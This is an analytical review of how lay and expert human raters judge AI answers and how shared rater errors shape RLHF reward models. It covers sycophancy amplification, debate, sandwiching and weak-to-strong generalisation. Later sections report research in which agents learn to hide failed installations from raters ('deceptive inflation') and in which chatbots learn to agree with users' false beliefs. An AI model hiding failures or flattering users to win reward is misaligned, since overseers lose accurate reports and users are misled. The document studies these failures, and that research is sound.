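A careful rater who cannot check an answer should admit it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that the AI would make up its answers, which were wrong almost every time.

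In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the researchers repeated it with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left the payment unchanged for "I don't know". The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically.

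| Experiment and measure | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Same experiment: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| With payment reminders: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| With payment reminders: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| With automatic AI answers: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| With automatic AI answers: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

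The first two rows of figures come from the first experiment with payment, in which participants also rated their confidence. Among unpaid participants, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. AI advice made people much more confident but only about a third as likely to be right. Some must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

Payment helped a little. Participants with AI gave more correct answers when they had money at stake, and they asked the AI less often where they had the choice. But they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. Under the payment rule, a typical paid participant with AI in the first of these experiments would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions. One without AI would have lost about 8 cents, and anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

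Developers might therefore get somewhat better labels by paying raters for accuracy, but they would first need to know which answers are right. An "unsure" button may also help less than they hope, since people rarely use one just after reading a fluent answer. The stakes in these experiments were small, though, and the questions were unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test an AI that is usually right, whose advice it would be reasonable to follow.

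### Giving raters sources, time or fewer answers

People do not always check sources that are available to them. Kim and colleagues let all participants search the web, and the AI's replies included links. Participants who never saw the AI searched the web on 92.9% of the questions and answered 74.2% correctly. Those who saw the AI's unhedged replies searched on only 19.1% and answered 63.9% correctly. The AI was wrong on half the questions, so a more accurate AI might have raised participants' accuracy instead.

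Participants said they based their answer on reading the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, but they clicked on a link in only 31% to 35%. One explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the AI was right. A developer who gives raters sources would need to check whether the raters open them.

It is unclear whether giving raters more time would make them more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's unhedged replies spent longer on each question than those without AI (2.13 minutes against 1.57) and were less accurate. Impersonal hedges also slowed people down without making them significantly more accurate. Neither result directly tests the effect of extra time, because the experiment did not vary how long people had.

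An AI can also withhold advice when it might be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that sometimes withheld its advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who did not tended to accept less. The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality the same, so the difference came from how people reacted to the AI withholding advice. Self-rated experts apparently found fewer recommendations less tiring. Less confident people may have felt left without help.

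### Critiques, debate and sandwiching

Researchers can test whether help brings lay judgment up to an expert's level with a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than lay people but less reliable than experts. Lay people then try to get good answers from the model, using whatever help the researchers want to test. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the results. If the lay people do as well as the experts would have, the help works for that task and that model.

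In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people a simple form of help with exam questions and questions about long passages by letting them talk to an unreliable chatbot. These participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it.

Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who could only read a fixed explanation, did no better than the model. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% of the questions right and the model got 52%. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, which had been right on 39% of those questions. Bowman and colleagues' participants may have done better because they could ask follow-up questions, but the two studies also used different models and questions. Jones and colleagues, however, found that conversation made people easier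 to mislead when the AI argued for a wrong answer.

Debate is meant to counter a misleading adviser by giving it an opponent. Two models argue for different answers, and a lay judge decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debating models read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

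Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the opponent helped, not just the extra information. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), however, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one short argument for each of two answers and found no benefit.

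The judges in these debates could not see the stories but were able to understand them, so a debater could settle a point by quoting a sentence. A quotation from a program would not help someone who cannot read C++ see which repair is correct. Debate may therefore help less where raters lack training.

AI-written critiques address this more directly, since they can point out a specific mistake. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it found more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and found a similar number of real bugs.

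Those reviewers knew how to program, so they could check a critique against the code. A lay rater would have to judge whether the critique was right, and one that confidently reported a nonexistent bug could lead them to reject a correct answer.

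## When an expert's rejection shows that the lay rater was wrong

An expert's disagreement with a lay rater shows that the lay rater was wrong only if the expert is right and both were judging the same thing. Both conditions hold for the C++ answer. In many other cases, the two are judging different things, or the expert has no better claim to decide.

### Four kinds of judgment

Some judgments concern a fact that someone can check. ChatGPT's repaired program still writes outside its list when the user enters 12, so an expert is right to reject it, and lay raters who accept it are wrong however many there are. Medical facts are often nearly as clear. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed on about 84% of answers on average. They agreed much less about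 how difficult the questions were.

A professional judgment of risk is harder to check, because the harm may reach only a few of the people who read the advice. Leaving painless gallstones alone suits most patients but may be unsafe for someone with a stone larger than 3 cm. A specialist who rejects this advice knows who is at risk and how serious the harm can be, which a patient usually doesn't. But the specialist is also deciding how much risk is acceptable, and good specialists can disagree about that.

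Lay readers know better than experts on other matters, and only the reader can say whether an answer addressed their worry. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields preferred AI-simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The researchers warn that replacing a term such as "NP-hard" with a general phrase can make a text easier to read but less precise. A reader who finds the new version clearer and a computer scientist who finds it vaguer may both be right.

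Finally, some judgments are about taste or values. The trained writers who rejected AI fiction that general readers liked did not show that those readers were wrong.

Rating one answer often requires all four kinds of judgment. For a reply about gallstones, a rater may have to judge whether the facts are right, whether the risk in the advice is acceptable, whether the explanation is clear, and whether the tone is suitable. If a lay rater and a surgeon prefer different replies, we can't tell from their choices alone which of these they disagreed about.

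### What developers want the choices for

Whose verdict should count also depends on what the developer is using raters for. Coyne describes three possible roles.

In the first, which Coyne calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant for the rating work. An outside expert's objection matters here only if the designers want what the expert wants. They presumably do when the subject is a drug dose, but they may not care what a physician thinks of the chatbot's tone.

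Raters can also provide evidence of a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or of what a community thinks. If the question is whether an expression offends people, an expert who is not offended does not show that the raters who were offended are wrong.

Under *authority*, raters decide the matter because they represent the public, as a legislature does. Coyne suggests this role for deciding whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a company's chatbot should say so is a political question, so an expert's vote counts the same as any other rater's.

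An expert's disagreement therefore shows that the lay rater was wrong only when raters are supplying evidence of a fact. In that case, the lay choice matters only as evidence of that fact, and the expert's judgment is better evidence.

But developers rarely make clear which role they have in mind for raters. Coyne points out that someone asked only which output they prefer need not be giving evidence about anything. OpenAI told its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whose idea of helpful they should apply. A lay rater who picks the polished C++ answer when asked for a preference may not be claiming that the code works. If a developer treats the choice as evidence that it does, the mistake is at least partly the developer's.

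Coyne proposes labeling each quality separately, using raters suited to judge it. Programmers could judge whether the code works, and beginners whether the explanation is clear. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give clarity when it conflicts with correctness.

### Labels without a stable preference

The argument so far assumes that the lay rater had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not reflect one. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale.

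In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In 44 of these, the question and reply were exactly the same both times. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as *non-attitudes*, or answers from people with no real opinion. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 looked like preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The 57% covers only cases the researchers had already picked out as inconsistent, so it does not mean that most labels reflect no real opinion.

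The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is. In 16.7% of cases where two requests meant the same thing, people's scores for them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. On average, the more consistent half of raters also scored harm 13.2 points higher than the other half. (Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference as the shift that filtering produces, but removing half the raters would normally move the average by only about half as much.) Random noise alone would have left the two halves with similar averages, so the inconsistency is not just noise. The consistent raters may still be wrong, since people can repeat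 the same mistake.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument applies most to questions of value and least to clear failures, such as code that crashes. But it suggests another explanation for some disagreements between lay raters and experts. If a rater would have chosen the other answer a day later, the expert's rejection shows that the label was uninformative, not that the rater preferred the wrong answer. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by asking raters some questions twice.

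### How experts can mislead

Experts may mark an answer down because they know that an AI wrote it, as the physicians in the HealthTap study seem to have done. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Do as AI say*. They gave 265 physicians advice about chest X-rays, labeled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Human experts wrote all of the advice, and some of it was deliberately wrong.

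| Effect on quality rating | 138 radiologists | 127 other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was wrong | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Label said AI | −0.53 | −0.22 (not significant) |

The radiologists were clearly better at marking down wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues also conclude that only the radiologists were averse to AI, but this is less certain because the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 could be due to chance. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment with the same materials, in which the label barely affected ratings from physicians who were not radiologists.

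Experts miss errors too. Each physician in the 2021 experiment received wrong advice on two cases, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis both times. So an expert's approval is weaker evidence than an expert's demonstration of an error.

Hiding the source may not be enough, because raters guess it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists compare GPT-4's advice with that of newspaper columnists. The participants guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, but about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This belief may have led them to prefer the advice, or they may have preferred it first and then assumed an expert wrote it. The study's design does not separate these explanations, because participants guessed the author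 instead of being told.

Evidence is mixed on whether authorship labels affect judgments of taste. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that these labels had no reliable effect on how much 254 readers enjoyed very short stories. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that both people and AI judges were biased toward text labeled as human-written. The AI judges chose AI-written passages 47.8% of the time when the passages were labeled correctly and 64.1% when they were labeled as human-written.

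Experts also disagree, sometimes so much that there is no single expert verdict for a lay rater to contradict. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 is usually considered poor. They differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over ADHD.

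In interviews, one of three psychiatrists said the first question was always whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried more that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not come back. The third looked for attention to the user's culture. A lay rater who accepts a reply that one of them rejects may be agreeing with one of the others.

The third psychiatrist also gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for "boundaries", because hardly any reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The psychiatrist's reason was that the AI cannot know how isolated a user is or whom else they can consult, though the scores could look like a penalty for omitting a stock phrase. Jafari and colleagues treat such disagreements between psychiatrists as a fundamental conflict. However, part of the low agreement comes from some psychiatrists being stricter overall,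 and that part would cancel out if they compared pairs of replies, as raters for reward models usually do.

Physicians agree more often about specific criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer met a stated requirement, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5%. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out information about the patient, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Fuller questions might therefore settle some disputes, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians disagreed mainly about treatments that may be equivalent and open questions with several reasonable answers, where a lay rater who sides against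 the expert has not made an error.

Length can sway experts as well. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer of about 290 words above a human answer of about 55 words, including on clinical accuracy. With only one pair of answers, we can't tell whether the short answer was less accurate or the physiotherapists marked it down for what it left out.

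### Usefulness, comprehension and unseen errors

The best argument for trusting lay preference is that advice helps only people who understand it and act on it. A specialist knows the vocabulary too well to notice what would confuse a patient, and cannot tell from the text whether it will calm a worried one. In the Stanford study by Kim and colleagues, clinicians' replies in internal medicine averaged 146 characters, about the length of a text message. Such a reply could leave the patient without an answer even if a colleague found nothing wrong with it.

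But people can be wrong about whether they have understood a text. Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found that readers understood human-written summaries of medical research better than AI-written ones, although they rated the two similarly.

Ratings and understanding can also rise together. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three summaries by experts, then asked a chatbot about three other pieces of research and read summaries it had tailored to their questions. They did better on comprehension questions about the tailored summaries and rated them higher. The tailoring may not be the cause, since everyone read the experts' summaries first and could ask questions only in the second part. The study also found that personalising summaries can introduce invented claims, so a reader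 could fully understand a summary, like it, and still come away believing something false.

The main reply to the argument from usefulness is that readers cannot consent to an error they cannot see. When a reader prefers a short answer that omits a rare side effect, an expert should respect that preference as a trade-off only if the reader knew about the omission. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed endorsements of the user's view, even though the questionnaire asked them to look for this behaviour. People who are asked only which reply they like would probably notice less.

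The reply applies only when the answer contains an error that can be seen, so it doesn't let experts decide which style a reader should enjoy. Researchers could apply it without assuming that experts know best, by showing raters the alleged error and letting them choose again. Raters who then switch were mistaken by their own standards, while those who understand the error and keep their choice have a preference that ignorance can't explain.

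### What a study must report

Before anyone calls a gap lay error, the study should report:

- the exact question each group answered, because "Was this helpful?" and "Is this correct?" can have different answers
- how the researchers established which answers were wrong, preferably with a test or a document and not only the experts' own ratings
- how often the experts agreed, whether they knew or could guess which answers came from AI, and how long the answers were
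- how often lay raters accepted or chose each wrong answer, since an average score can hide this, and whether they made the same choice when asked again.

Kaufman and colleagues' study of AI-written assertions comes close. Programmers judged whether the assertions were correct, running the code shows who was right, and the results for individual functions show which errors most people missed. The study did not test whether people would make the same judgments a second time.

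## What reward-learning theory predicts from shared rater errors

The studies so far measured what people choose or accept. Reward-learning theory predicts what a reward model would learn from those choices and how that model would then change a chatbot's answers.

Suppose that each question in a set has a plain correct answer and a fluent wrong one, and that 60% of lay raters choose the wrong one. People do sometimes share errors this widely. Nine in ten of the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study failed to recognise the wrong assertion about lists, although they were judging one assertion, not choosing between two.

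### Why a larger panel does not remove a shared error

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows.

| Independent raters | Majority wrong if each rater errs 40% of the time | Majority wrong if each rater errs 60% of the time |
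|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Lay raters are presumably right about most questions. If the fluent wrong answer attracts 60% of them on one question in ten and 20% on the other nine, a single rater is wrong 24% of the time, a majority of a five-person panel 12%, and a majority of a very large one 10%. A developer who checked the labels would see them improve as the panel grew. But the remaining errors are on the questions with persuasive wrong answers, and the large panel gets nearly all of those questions wrong.

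*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of fallible solvers can become reliable, proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists things voters may share, including evidence, concepts and even noise or heat in the room. Secret voting does not solve the problem, because the same thing can mislead voters who never influence one another.

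A shared error is different from correlation between raters, though the two are easy to confuse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) separate them in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where they consider whether stress could change what raters prefer. Correlation makes a sample less informative. By their arithmetic, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If all 1,000 shared that correlation, *Odds Law* calculates that they would provide about as much as ten. But correlation alone doesn't move the average towards either answer. A systematic shift in what raters prefer does, even when they are fully independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters, so their paper supports the arithmetic but not the claim about stress.

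### From votes to a reward, and from the reward to answers

The 60–40 split gives the fluent wrong answer the same lead as in the first section, ln 1.5 or about 0.41. More labels only make the estimate of this lead more precise. With 100 labels on a pair, the standard error is about 0.20, so the reward model might by chance score the two answers almost equally. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.02, and the reward model will reliably score the wrong answer higher.

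Random mistakes shrink the lead without reversing it. If half the raters clicked at random and the rest still split 60–40, the wrong answer would win 55% of the choices and lead by 0.20.

Expert labels can reverse a reward model's preference for persuasive wrong answers. Suppose crowd raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, while experts choose the right one 95% of the time and supply a share e of the labels on these pairs. The wrong answer then wins 0.6(1 − e) + 0.05e of the choices, which falls below half once e exceeds about 18%. If experts supplied half of the labels, the right answer's reward would be higher by about 0.73. Experts who were right only 80% of the time would have to supply more than 25% of the labels to reverse the preference. Expert labels on easy questions would not help, because they do not count toward these shares.

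Suppose the chatbot gives the fluent wrong answer 30% of the time before training on the reward. Ideal RLHF reweights each answer by e^(βr), where β is 1/τ from the first section and a higher β means more optimisation pressure. If the wrong answer leads by ln 1.5 in reward, its odds are multiplied by 1.5^β. The table also includes a chatbot that starts with 1% wrong answers.

| Use of the reward | Wrong answers, starting from 30% | Wrong answers, starting from 1% |
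|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| RLHF, β = 5 | 76% | 7% |
| Best-of-4 | 76% | 4% |
| Best-of-16 | 99.7% | 15% |

The best-of-N figures assume that all wrong answers get the same reward and all right answers get the same lower reward. The user then gets a right answer only if all N draws are right. The size of the gap between the two rewards makes no difference, so a 51–49 split among raters in favor of wrong answers would give the same result as a 60–40 split.

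Real scores also depend on other qualities, and many right answers will outscore many wrong ones. If those qualities give the scores in each group a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the share of wrong answers from 30% to only about 46%. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

### When optimisation makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. They study sycophancy, in the sense of endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For any behaviour, let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Under ideal RLHF,

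new rate − old rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the chatbot's answers before training and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same answers. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have larger weights e^(βr).

The change also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the old rate, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behaviour, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the worked example at β = 1, p is 0.3, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15, so the change is 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 0.09. This is the rise from 30% to 39%. When the chatbot almost never shows the behaviour, there is little to amplify, and p(1 − p) is small. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but it uses the rank of an answer's score instead of its size.

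When β is small, the condition reduces to whether answers with the behaviour have a higher average reward than the others. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters with their *mixed-pair bias statistic*. They take every pair that contains one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing one into log-odds, and average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the statistic equals the reward gap. In the worked example, every mixed pair splits 60–40, so the statistic is 0.41.

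The statistic can be negative even when raters prefer the behaviour in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences against it can outweigh many weak preferences for it. Suppose that 90% of the wrong answers are polished and chosen by 60% of raters, while the other 10% are obviously bad and chosen by 1%. Raters still choose the wrong answer in 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are about +0.41 for the polished answers and −4.60 for the bad ones, and their weighted average is −0.09, so the reward model on average scores wrong answers slightly below right ones.

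Despite this negative average, the reward raises the share of wrong answers from 30% to 37% at β = 1, because training nearly eliminates the obviously bad ones and favours the polished ones. Wrong answers become slightly rarer only under weak optimisation, with β below about 0.095. A developer who looked only at average scores could conclude that the reward discourages errors when it in fact selects for persuasive ones.

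Stronger optimisation can also reduce errors. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few correct answers score very highly. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong at first and that every wrong answer scores 1, while 90% of right answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. The share of wrong answers rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% at β = 2, where the right answers that score 3 dominate. More optimisation may therefore reduce errors if some raters recognise an excellent correction and reward it strongly.

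Raters' preferences also predict the learned reward less reliably when the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices poorly. In one example with four answers, the statistic is positive (0.32) but the fitted reward gap is slightly negative (−0.07). Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap must be positive if the statistic is large enough relative to the model's average error in predicting choices.

### Measured reward gaps for agreeing with the user

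Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's opinion added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they instructed a chatbot to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

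The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, which would push a chatbot towards the user's mistake. The share was similar across the three reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. Developers of commercial chatbots often use much larger reward models.

To test whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, the researchers then split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N to answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the reward shapes behaviour, but the link from raters to reward remains theoretical here because the researchers did not measure the raters' choices.

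The 30–40% figure has other weaknesses. It measures how often the gap is positive but not how large it is. Some prompts don't contain a clear false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and another prompt asks for the chatbot's favourite colour. The two sets of answers may have differed in style, since the chatbot wrote them under different instructions. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length, and they warn that the reward models may have preferred an assertive or encouraging tone with less hedging.

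That last weakness may be relevant to confident errors. If tone produced part of the gap, the reward models gave wrong answers higher scores partly because those answers sounded surer. We can't tell from the experiment how large that part is.

The mathematics applies to confident errors because g can stand for any behaviour, but the measured percentage does not, since it comes from prompts in which a user has taken a position. Raters may choose an agreeing answer because it seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment, and neither motive applies when the user just asks how to fix a C++ program. Raters who share the user's misconception may also prefer an answer that repeats it, and this motive does carry over because it applies whether or not the user mentioned the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this effect is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also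 rates the answers, but they did not test this.

Their proposed remedy is harder to apply to confident errors than to agreement. It lowers the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the worked example, the equivalent penalty on wrong answers would be 0.41. A program can often recognise agreement by comparing the answer with the user's message, but to penalise confident errors it would have to know which answers are wrong. A penalty on confidence alone would also punish direct, correct answers.

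### Raters who see only part of the evidence

Even careful, sceptical raters can reward the wrong behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who see only part of what an AI did, form a belief about the rest, and choose whichever result seems better given that belief. If a developer trains on these choices as though the raters had seen everything, the learned reward measures how good the AI's work looks to the raters.

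In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can skip the second installation, which may fail, or try it and either show or hide any error message. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who considers hiding unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error, so the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent makes raters overestimate its work more than an ideal agent would and scores better as a result, whether or not it intends to deceive.

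Training can also produce the opposite fault. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater would rather not read a long log. But a rater who is too suspicious of silence will prefer the log as proof of success. The agent then learns to provide unnecessary detail, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. They prove that an agent that is optimal by the raters' view but not in reality must show at least one of the two faults, compared with an agent that is optimal in reality but not by the raters' view. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, provided that what the raters see depends only on what happened, not on chance.

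A lay rater reading the C++ answers is in a similar position, because they can see the whole program but cannot tell whether it works. Deceptive inflation would correspond to confident wording on wrong answers, and overjustification to long explanations that reassure the rater without helping the user. This comparison goes slightly beyond the model, although Lang and colleagues also mention evaluators who do not fully understand what they see.

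Knowing what raters believe would help a developer only in some cases. Lang and colleagues tested a corrected method on simulated raters whose beliefs the developer knew exactly. The method produced the best behaviour in three out of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, different reward functions fitted the choices equally well, so collecting more choices could not identify the right one. Similarly, if two C++ repairs look the same to every lay rater, the raters' choices contain no information about which one works.

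### Why agreement and held-out labels do not reveal the problem

Developers often check crowd labels by measuring how much raters agree. In the worked example, where 60% of raters choose the wrong answer, two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The rate would be the same if 60% chose the right answer. If 90% chose the wrong answer, agreement would rise to 82% and the labels would look better. Removing raters who disagreed with the majority on these questions would remove the ones who were right.

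Li and Cai (2026) give the general argument in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a study of how a model learns from several unreliable supervisors. Each supervisor's label equals the truth plus an error. If the truth were higher by some amount and every error lower by the same amount, the labels would be the same. Disagreement between supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ but cannot reveal an error they all share.

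Guides to annotation make the same point by separating reliability (consistency between raters) from validity (whether the labels measure the right thing). *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, gives the example of annotators who record student engagement by counting raised hands. They could agree perfectly and still miss most of what engagement means. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting agreement with evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an outside reference.

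Testing a reward model on new crowd labels has the same weakness. In the earlier mixture, 60% of raters err on one question in ten and 20% err on the rest. A reward model that always favours the crowd's more popular answer will match 78% of new crowd labels, while one that always favours the correct answer will match 76%. The developer would choose the first model, even though it is wrong on every question with a persuasive error.

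Labels from reliable experts can determine how much to trust each supervisor. In Li and Cai's theory, the number of such labels needed depends mainly on how many ways of combining the supervisors remain unresolved, and it does not grow with the size of the learning model's representation. A small, well-chosen set of verified answers might therefore be enough. But Li and Cai prove their result for linear models with squared error, and reward models are nonlinear and trained with a different loss.

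### The opposing prediction

All of these derivations assume that the reward model reproduces its raters' choices. A capable model might do better, because pretraining may already have given it enough information to identify the correct answer. Since raters choose correctly on most questions, the model might learn to favour correct answers and treat the persuasive errors as noise. This is plausible because, in the mixture above, a reward model that learned to choose the correct answer would match the crowd's labels only two percentage points less often than one that learned the crowd's exact habits.

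A model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, which researchers call *weak-to-strong generalisation*. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training large models on labels from smaller ones. The large models were almost always more accurate than the small models that labelled their data. On language tasks, the largest often closed more than half of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on true labels. Larger models also copied fewer of the small model's errors.

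The results for reward modelling were much weaker. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the large models usually closed only about 10% of the gap. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained in this simple way on infinite data should imitate its supervisor perfectly. They also expect easily learned systematic errors to be a particular risk.

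Their experiment did not test whether a reward model can overcome errors that people share. The supervisors were small models, and the "true" labels for reward modelling were human preferences, so if people preferred a fluent wrong answer, that preference would have counted as correct.

Later work gives several reasons why a student might surpass its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises earlier explanations in which the student has more capacity, has stronger constraints on what it learns, or stops training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. In Li and Cai's theory, a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

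This suggests that the kind of mistake raters make matters as much as how often they make it. A reward model will probably learn a preference for confident or longer answers, because that preference follows a simple pattern that a language model can easily represent. A mistaken belief about one C++ function has no such pattern, and a reward model that already encodes accurate information about C++ might not learn it.

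Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) removed the human labels entirely in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and where a pretrained model can predict each label from the others, then trains the model on that set. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model, and somewhat less well with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model evidently had the knowledge to reject many popular errors.

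On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the method clearly beat training on crowd labels. However, each training pair had one human label, while the test used the majority of four. The method may have won by avoiding random mistakes, and the test could not detect an error that most people share.

Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model without human labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model assigned these scores, so they might reflect its biases. The method can draw on knowledge that raters lack, but it cannot identify an arbitrary preference. It failed completely on a test in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing indicated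 to the model that this feature mattered.

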